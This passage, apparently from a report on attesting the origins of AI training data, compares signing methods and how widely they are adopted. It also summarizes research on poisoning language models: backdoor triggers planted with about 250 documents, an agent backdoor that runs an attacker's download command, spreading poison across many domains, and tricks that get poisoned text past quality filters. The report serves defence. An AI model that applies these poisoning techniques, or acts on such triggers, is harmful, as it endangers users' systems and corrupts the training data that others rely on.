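| Digests in web archive files | The stored page is the one that the crawler hashed | The crawler | Common in large crawls |
| Signed web archives (WACZ) | A particular archiver signed this capture at about this time | The archiver, a certificate authority and a timestamp service | Small collections |
| Signed HTTP exchanges | Someone with the domain's signing key issued this page | Each website | Only sites that have set them up |
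| Notarized TLS sessions | The domain's server sent this page, if the notary is honest | The crawler and an independent notary | Individual pages |
| C2PA credentials on media | A particular signer issued this picture or video | The publisher or camera maker, and sites that process the file | Some media, but little ordinary text |

**Digests in archive files.** Crawlers usually store pages in WARC, the standard web archive format, which has a field for a digest of each page. Common Crawl fills in this field, but it uses SHA-1, an older hash function for which researchers have constructed pairs of different files with the same digest. Anyone who later downloads the archive can use the digests to find pages that have changed in storage. But if the digests are unsigned, an intruder can replace them along with the pages.

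WACZ, a web archive format that Webrecorder announced in 2021, lets archivers sign the content they collect. The Library of Congress's *Sustainability of Digital Formats* describes it as a zipped package of WARC files with an index. In the signed version, the archiver signs a manifest of the package's files. She can use a bare key, which leaves her anonymous, or the key behind her domain's TLS certificate. With a domain key, a separate service also timestamps the signature, and a verifier checks that the timestamp is within ten minutes of the claimed time. The index also has a digest for each page, so a reader can check one page without loading the whole archive.

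A crawler could sign every page it collects this way without asking any website. But the signature identifies only the archiver, and Kreymer and colleagues make no guarantee about what the web server sent. That may be enough in court, where an archiver can testify about how she captured a page. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Web Archives* describes work on using signed archives as legal evidence, and the Harvard Library Innovation Lab has written a small library for signing them. The PyPI page for Webrecorder's own tool still describes the signing feature as alpha-quality and subject to change. A lab that runs its own crawler would gain little from signing archives this way instead of signing a manifest.

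With **signed HTTP exchanges**, the website signs each page together with its address, and anyone can check the signature later. A crawler could then pass on proof of what the site had published, which ordinary HTTPS responses don't provide because they contain no such signature. But as Kreymer and colleagues point out, web servers have to support a new protocol and format first. Coverage would therefore grow only as fast as sites adopted it.

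Many site owners have little reason to do this work for AI companies. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 2025 more than a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, had chosen to block AI crawlers. Signed exchanges also wouldn't stop someone who buys an expired domain. A certificate authority would issue the new owner a valid certificate, and he could sign the poisoned picture himself, though a digest in the dataset's index would catch the change.

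**Notarized TLS sessions.** The crawler can instead share its side of the connection with an independent notary. The two jointly compute the session keys so that neither can forge the server's messages alone, and the notary then signs a record of what arrived. The website doesn't have to change anything or know about the notary. If the crawler and the notary collude, though, they can fabricate any page. The joint computation also makes each page slower and more expensive to fetch. This is tolerable for proving the contents of a single page but would be a serious burden for a crawl of billions, and no large public crawl appears to work this way.

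Besides the credentials for whole datasets discussed earlier, a publisher can embed a C2PA credential in a single photograph or video. A crawler that keeps the file intact also keeps a statement from the publisher, or even from the camera, that others can check. The credential contains a hash of the file, so if a website resizes the photograph, the hash no longer matches unless the site signs a new credential that records the change. The 1.8 million altered pictures in Conceptual Captions suggest that this would happen often. For text, C2PA's guidance relies on separate sidecar files, which websites would have to publish and crawlers would have to collect. Language models train mostly on text, so these credentials currently cover little of their training data.

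Of the five methods, only signed exchanges and C2PA credentials provide a statement from the origin itself, and they depend on adoption by a huge number of people unconnected to the dataset. The methods that a crawler's operator can adopt alone could cover everything the crawler collects, but they provide less evidence of where it came from.

### If 99.9% of documents had attested origins

Even if websites cooperated and 99.9% of a billion-document dataset had attested origins, a million documents would still have none. An attacker may need very few of those to poison the dataset.

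Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch to find out how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after seeing the trigger and wrote normally otherwise. With 250 documents it succeeded in models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 documents weren't enough. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the attack didn't require more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

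In the billion-document dataset, an attacker would therefore need to write only one in every 4,000 of the unattested documents. Coverage would have to exceed 99.999975% to leave fewer than 250 documents without an attested origin.

This calculation extrapolates somewhat beyond the experiment. If the documents average 1,000 tokens, a billion of them would contain about four times as much text as Souly and colleagues' largest dataset. Gibberish is also a fairly harmless behavior to teach a model. In a related test, where the trigger made the model switch to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

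Later experiments suggest that more harmful behavior takes more poisoned data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models from scratch and turned them into agents that type commands on a user's computer. Their poisoned documents, written to look like ordinary technical text, stated that the right response to a certain trigger was a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear naturally in a user's request. The poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the pretraining text, and all later training data was clean.

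The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of such requests. The rate was 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion, so the backdoor got stronger with model size in the range tested.

By their figures, 0.1% of the text was about half a million documents. They also tried only 2,500 documents with a different trigger, a string of rare characters, which had been much less effective even at 0.1%. The model then issued the command on 1.4% of prompts with the trigger and none without it. This was a single training run, and they didn't test the file-path trigger with so few documents, so the number needed for a reliable backdoor of this kind is still unknown.

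Attesting 99.9% of documents would be an obstacle to an attacker using Hu and colleagues' main dose. The unattested documents would make up 0.1% of the dataset, and if they were of average length, the attacker would have to write all of them to reach that dose.

It matters whether an attacker needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the data. Fine-tuning results mostly support a fixed number. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a hidden tool-call backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter model across 161 training runs with different data mixtures. The backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples and often worked with about 1,000 or more. Its success had no steady relationship to the share of poisoned data.

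Adding clean data can even help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples meant to make it answer in German whenever the user's name was Michael. The model never learned the behavior from those examples alone, but it did when clean examples were added to the training set. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned. Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than web crawls, so neither result shows what would happen in a dataset of a billion documents, but both are reasons not to rely on dilution.

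At Graf and colleagues' rate of 0.13%, an attacker who picked pages at random would have to try about 190,000 to get 250 documents into a dataset. Automated commenting could do that, and an attacker who chose only pages with comment sections would need far fewer. The type of poison also matters. Graf and colleagues planted comments that favored one company over a rival, and larger models kept less of this bias after instruction tuning than smaller ones did. Hu and colleagues found the opposite for their backdoor.

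People already serve crawlers bad text on purpose. Zhang and colleagues traced the output of three tools that opponents of AI run on websites. Two are tarpits, which trap crawlers in endless generated pages, and the third, Poison Fountain, serves text and code with deliberate mistakes. They found 564 distinct documents from these tools in Common Crawl, and one tarpit page in FineWeb, a filtered dataset made from it. That is more than 250 documents, but the comparison is loose because most of them don't seem to have passed FineWeb's filters and they weren't all repeating one trigger. Zhang and colleagues don't show that the documents affected any model.

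### Accountable and removable sources

A lab could exclude every document that wasn't signed at its origin. In a corpus of one billion documents, it would lose one million, or a thousandth of its data, if 99.9% were signed, and 900 million if only 10% were. So few pages are signed today that the lab would be left with almost nothing. Coverage would have to be very high before a lab could practically require signatures.

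By then, attackers would probably sign their pages too. A certificate shows that someone controls a domain, not that the person is honest, and anyone can get one for free. People who run Poison Fountain on their sites could sign its output, and the signatures would be valid.

Still, a signed origin helps once someone finds a poisoned document. The lab can look up who signed it, remove everything else from the same source and refuse that source in future crawls. It can also pass the signed page to other labs, which can check the signature themselves to confirm what the site published. A site that wants people to keep using its text then has a reason to monitor what appears on its pages.

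This is useful because filters that judge the text itself are unreliable. Hu and colleagues point out that when so little poison is enough, a filter has to catch nearly all of it. Zhang and colleagues found mistakes in 66.5% of the code samples from Poison Fountain, yet 93.6% passed a public filtering pipeline, close to the 95.0% for real code. For one tarpit's text, adding a period to the end of each paragraph raised the share that passed from 16.4% to 91.9%. These filters check whether a document looks well formed, not whether it is correct. To remove a whole source, a developer needs to recognize only the first bad document in it. Hu and colleagues therefore argue that developers should treat the origin of their training data as part of an agent's security.

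Anyone with a crawl's index can remove a whole domain without signatures from websites, because crawlers record the address of each page. A signature from the site adds proof that the page came from there and that nobody at the lab or the crawler made it up. That proof matters in a dispute between organizations, but much less to a lab that trusts its own crawler.

An attacker can also use many sources, so that removing one doesn't stop the attack. He could spread 250 documents over 250 cheap domains, or post them as comments on 250 respectable sites. In the second case, removing the sources would penalize sites that had only allowed comments, and the sites' signatures would cover text by someone they couldn't identify either.

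Accountability works better for publishers with a reputation to lose, and some of them can provide it without a new web protocol. A newspaper that licenses its archive to a lab can deliver the articles as files, leave out readers' comments and sign a manifest. The lab then gets a stable, versioned dataset from a known publisher without using a crawler.

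## How far has industry adopted these practices for datasets?

By late 2026, there are usable standards and tools for signing, and at least one large company signs every model it publishes. For datasets, the evidence is still mostly of plans. Publishers could already sign their datasets with free software. For example, a newspaper that licenses its archive to a lab could sign a manifest of the files. It is harder to find out how many publishers do this, because discussions of signing in AI often fail to distinguish between the existence of a standard, the existence of a tool, the signing of models, and the signing of datasets.

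### Formats and tools

Describing a dataset in a standard format, SPDX or CycloneDX, is the most mature of these practices. For signing, OpenSSF's *AI/ML Security Working Group* describes Model Signing 1.0 as a way to sign and verify machine learning models, and doesn't mention datasets. The software can sign a folder of data, but it labels the result a model signature.

The program for the working group's May 2026 panel at the Open Source Summit (2026) listed five areas of work: model provenance, model signing, checking very large models on GPUs, securing communication between AI agents and their tools, and AI systems that find and patch software flaws. None of the five mentions datasets, even though Gan and Ghodsi had already tried GPU checking on them. Someone in the group may still be working on dataset signatures, since a conference program doesn't list all of a group's work.

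Provenance tools exist too, but they don't yet fit together well. Two Dell engineers, Sun and Evans (2026), told an OpenSSF conference in October that AI models "remain outside established provenance frameworks" such as SLSA and in-toto. They combined a program that tracks which jobs used which data with hardware attestation and Sigstore signing, but had to add adapters to turn the tracking records into signed evidence. Their pipeline can detect stages that nobody verified or that ran out of order. An organization could copy this if it had two security researchers to spare, but most don't.

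Tools that generate bills of materials are easier to find. Friedman and Leiserson count at least two open-source projects and several companies that offer them. But according to *ES-Trace* (2026), existing generators commonly take their information from model cards. If the publisher never recorded a digest of the training data, these generators have none to include.

### Who signs models, and what happens to data

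NVIDIA is the clearest case of adoption. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog, a download site for AI software. The site shows a "Signed" badge, and NVIDIA's command-line tool lists which models have a signed version.

NVIDIA signs each model just before publication, so customers can't use the signature to detect problems that arose during training. For Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the signed models, a customer can confirm that she has the copy NVIDIA posted, but the signature doesn't cover the training data, which Meta chose. Customers following the instructions also fetch NVIDIA's certificate from NGC, the same service that provides the model. An intruder who controlled NGC could perhaps replace the model, signature and certificate together, so a careful customer would keep a certificate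 she had obtained earlier.

The Coalition for Secure AI describes three levels of maturity for model signing. At the first, a publisher signs the model alone. At the second, signatures also link the model to its dependencies, including training data. At the third, structured attestations record how the developer made the model, in a form that automated policies can check. NVIDIA's account matches the first level, and neither NVIDIA nor the coalition mentions signatures on NVIDIA's datasets.

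Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, has tried a different approach. In the version that OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes, the site signs each model in the background when its author uploads it, using the author's Kaggle identity and Sigstore. Visitors see whether the signature is valid and can check it themselves. OpenSSF writes at one point that it "integrated" signing into Kaggle, but elsewhere calls the work a prototype and an experiment, so this is weak evidence of routine use. OpenSSF also suggests that sites hosting datasets could do the same, and Kaggle would be an obvious place to start.

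Hugging Face lets users sign their uploads with GPG keys, an older kind of signing key that users have to manage themselves. In 2024 Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote that few users did, probably because managing keys is tedious and error-prone and signing slows uploads.

Publishers of open datasets do offer fixed versions, which they need before they can sign anything. Hugging Face keeps its datasets in git repositories, so a developer can pin FineWeb, or the Dolma dataset from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), to one revision and get the same files next year. Common Crawl gives every crawl its own name and stores a SHA-1 digest for each page. But a pinned revision only shows the developer that she has the same files as before. She still has to trust Hugging Face that the Dolma files are the ones Ai2 published.

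By April 2024, Google had gone somewhat further internally. Its data-loading libraries accepted version identifiers from its dataset catalog, which let engineers trace a job back to the exact snapshot it had read. The catalog also held a digest for each version, but Google was still investigating signatures.

The leading labs publish less about their data. System cards, the reports that labs release alongside new models, tend to describe training data by broad type. The 2025 system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 mention public web data, third-party data, and material from users and contractors. An outsider can't match these descriptions to any set of files. The labs may keep much better records internally.

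### What 97,940 generated bills contain

In the largest study of AI bills of materials so far, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) collected records for 2.9 million public models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They ran a free OWASP tool on each model to generate a CycloneDX bill from its public metadata and documentation.

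The publishers didn't write these bills, and many may never have heard of the format. The study therefore measures how much information is available to put in a bill, not how many organizations have adopted them, and it would be misleading to say that AI bills of materials are "54% complete".

The tool scores each bill out of 100. It divides the fields into five categories and awards points for the share of fields present in each:

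| Category | Maximum points | Average share present | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.75% | 16.4 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.9 |
| Links to outside sources | 10 | 68.02% | 6.8 |

The points add up to about 57, and penalties for missing fields bring the mean down to 54.31. Even that score is inflated, because every model starts with 20 points for required fields that the tool fills in itself, such as the format's name and the bill's serial number. The lowest score in the study was 46.6. Nearly every bill had a description of the model, but only 211 of the descriptions contained anything beyond placeholder text.

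The tool also misses some information. None of the 97,940 bills had an entry for intended use or training information. Many model cards discuss intended use, so its absence from the bills probably reflects how the tool reads the cards. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction rules may affect which fields appear.

Bills of materials for 38,542 models, or 39%, named at least one dataset. The share was 65% for models that linked to a research paper and 35% for the rest, which suggests that academic habits influence whether datasets are named more than security practice does.

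Without hashes, dataset names would show which developers to contact after an incident, but not which release each had used. A developer's list of datasets may also be incomplete. For example, someone who fine-tunes a published model might name only their own few thousand examples and leave out the much larger dataset used to train the original model.

License information has similar gaps. *ES-Trace* cites research by Longpre and colleagues that followed 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one item had no declared license.

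The sample leaves out private models and those with few downloads, and 84% of the models in it are text generators. It can't show what developers of closed commercial models record about their data.

### Signing rates for software

Software began adopting these practices long before datasets did, so its signing rates give some idea of what to expect for data. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) compared signing on Maven Central (Java), Docker Hub (container images), PyPI (Python) and Hugging Face, including only projects with at least five versions.

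Hugging Face came last, with signatures on about 1,240 of the 2.02 million commits (recorded changes) made to its models in 2023. That is 0.06%, which the study rounds to 0.1%. Only 296 of the signatures were valid. The researchers couldn't find out why the others failed, because Hugging Face doesn't publish its users' keys and declined to share them. Both this study and the one by Erfan and colleagues left out datasets, so neither gives a signing rate for them.

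Newer figures for software come from PyPI (2025), from Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, from Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, and, for public code repositories in general, from *Claimed or Attested?* (2026):

| What the source counted | Period | Share with a signature or attestation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files on Maven Central | 2023 | 97.1% | *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* |
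| Image versions on Docker Hub | 2023 | 1.0% | *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* |
| Files on PyPI | 2023 | 0.2% | *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* |
| Commits to Hugging Face models | 2023 | 0.1% | *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* |
| Uploads to PyPI | 2025 | 17% | PyPI |
| Packages on four registries, latest release only | 2026 | 2.0–6.6%, depending on the registry | Solarin and colleagues |
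| Regularly updated npm packages, any release | 2024–2026 | 43% | Santos-Grueiro |
| Regularly updated PyPI packages, any release | 2024–2026 | 40% | Santos-Grueiro |
| 5.87 billion public commits | Up to 2026 | 17.59% | *Claimed or Attested?* |

The recent figures differ because they measure different things. Solarin and colleagues include huge numbers of packages that nobody has updated in years. Santos-Grueiro includes only packages with at least four releases since April 2024, and in one sample deliberately favors frequent publishers, who often automate their releases. Active projects also account for many of the uploads that PyPI counts. So a minority of packages have attestations, but they include many of the most active ones.

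The fairest comparison for Hugging Face is with other commits, but the 17.59% needs adjusting because GitHub automatically signs changes that people make through its website. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found correct signatures on 33% of the commits in a set of popular repositories, but on only 9.65% after excluding bots and changes made on the website. That is still more than 150 times Hugging Face's rate in 2023, although popular software projects are not typical.

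Signing rates are higher where the registry automates signing or requires it. Maven Central requires a signature on every file. PyPI let package authors attach GPG-style signatures by hand until May 2023, but only 1.2% of files had one from 2015 to 2023. Its newer attestations come from automated publishing workflows, which don't need a long-lived key, and they reached 17% of uploads in 2025. The Kaggle experiment applies the same idea to models.

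The first publishers to sign datasets probably won't be typical. Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from source and compare the results with the published files. Packages with provenance did much better, but mostly for other reasons. On npm, using the recorded source commit instead of guessing it raised the share they could verify by 1.5 percentage points. Even with guessing, packages with provenance were 24.5 points ahead of the general sample. Projects that adopt attestations tend to have orderly releases already, and an early signed dataset may likewise come from a team whose data was already in good shape.

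Signatures also achieve little if nobody checks them. Since November 2025, pnpm, a program that installs npm packages, has had an optional setting that blocks any release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public repositories that use it. With the setting on, 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages wouldn't install, and 14 of those failures came from a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. The rule can help only when earlier releases had evidence of origin, which was true of 17.5% of the npm packages in a census of attacks. A similar rule would rarely apply to datasets, because almost none have such evidence to compare.

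### Why uptake is slow

The computation needed for hashing is probably a minor obstacle. At a gigabyte per second, one machine can hash fifty terabytes in about 14 hours, and a hundred machines could finish in under ten minutes. Friedman and Leiserson warn that very large datasets can be difficult to hash, but their example is a collection of documents in a shared repository, where the harder problem may be that people keep changing the files.

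Staff time is a more serious obstacle. Chaudhuri and colleagues found provenance difficult to add to existing training workflows, and they recommend first giving every dataset a permanent version and identifier. A team that overwrites its files in place has to change how it works before it can sign anything. Publishers may also resist extra steps. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier et al., 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who build software with them. Publishers blamed incomplete documentation partly on time pressure, and the governance tools they most wanted were ones that would make releases easier. Under 6% of the roughly 2,500 people contacted took part, so respondents may care more about the subject than most.

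Immature tools are clearly part of the explanation. NVIDIA signed all its models around the time the model-signing software reached version 1.0, and the coalition's case study calls the change "seamless". Datasets have no equivalent signing format yet. The coalition also foresees trouble when some suppliers offer full provenance and others offer only a signature, because a buyer's software must handle both. Still, publishers have long been able to put a list of SHA-256 digests next to a dataset and sign the list with an ordinary key. More of them would surely have done so if customers had insisted.

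Customers don't seem to be insisting on these practices. When Rajbahadur and colleagues asked ten practitioners what a bill of materials should contain, the answers about data covered eight topics, including lineage, licenses and personal information, but not digests. In a survey by Ajibode and colleagues, 31.4% of people who reuse models traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent, mainly out of concern for quality and reliability. Friedman and Leiserson add that buyers struggle to ask for useful information when there is no agreed minimum.

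Governments may create some of the missing demand. Annex IV of the EU AI Act calls for documentation of training datasets and their provenance, but not for a bill of materials, and the G7's minimum elements are voluntary. Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to already produce AI bills of materials internally, possibly in anticipation of government requirements.

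The last explanation is that developers don't want to disclose their training data. Many of the largest treat it as a trade secret, and an exact record of which books went into a model could also help an author who wants to sue. These are strong reasons not to publish a list of sources. Even publishing a digest for every record would let anyone with a copy of a novel test whether that exact file was in the dataset.

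Secrecy is a poor reason for not signing a dataset. A lab can sign a manifest, keep it private and show it only to an auditor. It could also publish a single digest of the whole dataset without revealing the contents. Nor does secrecy explain the missing signatures on open datasets such as FineWeb and Dolma, which anyone can download. The better explanations for those are that there is no standard dataset signature, no hub applies one automatically, and few users would check it.
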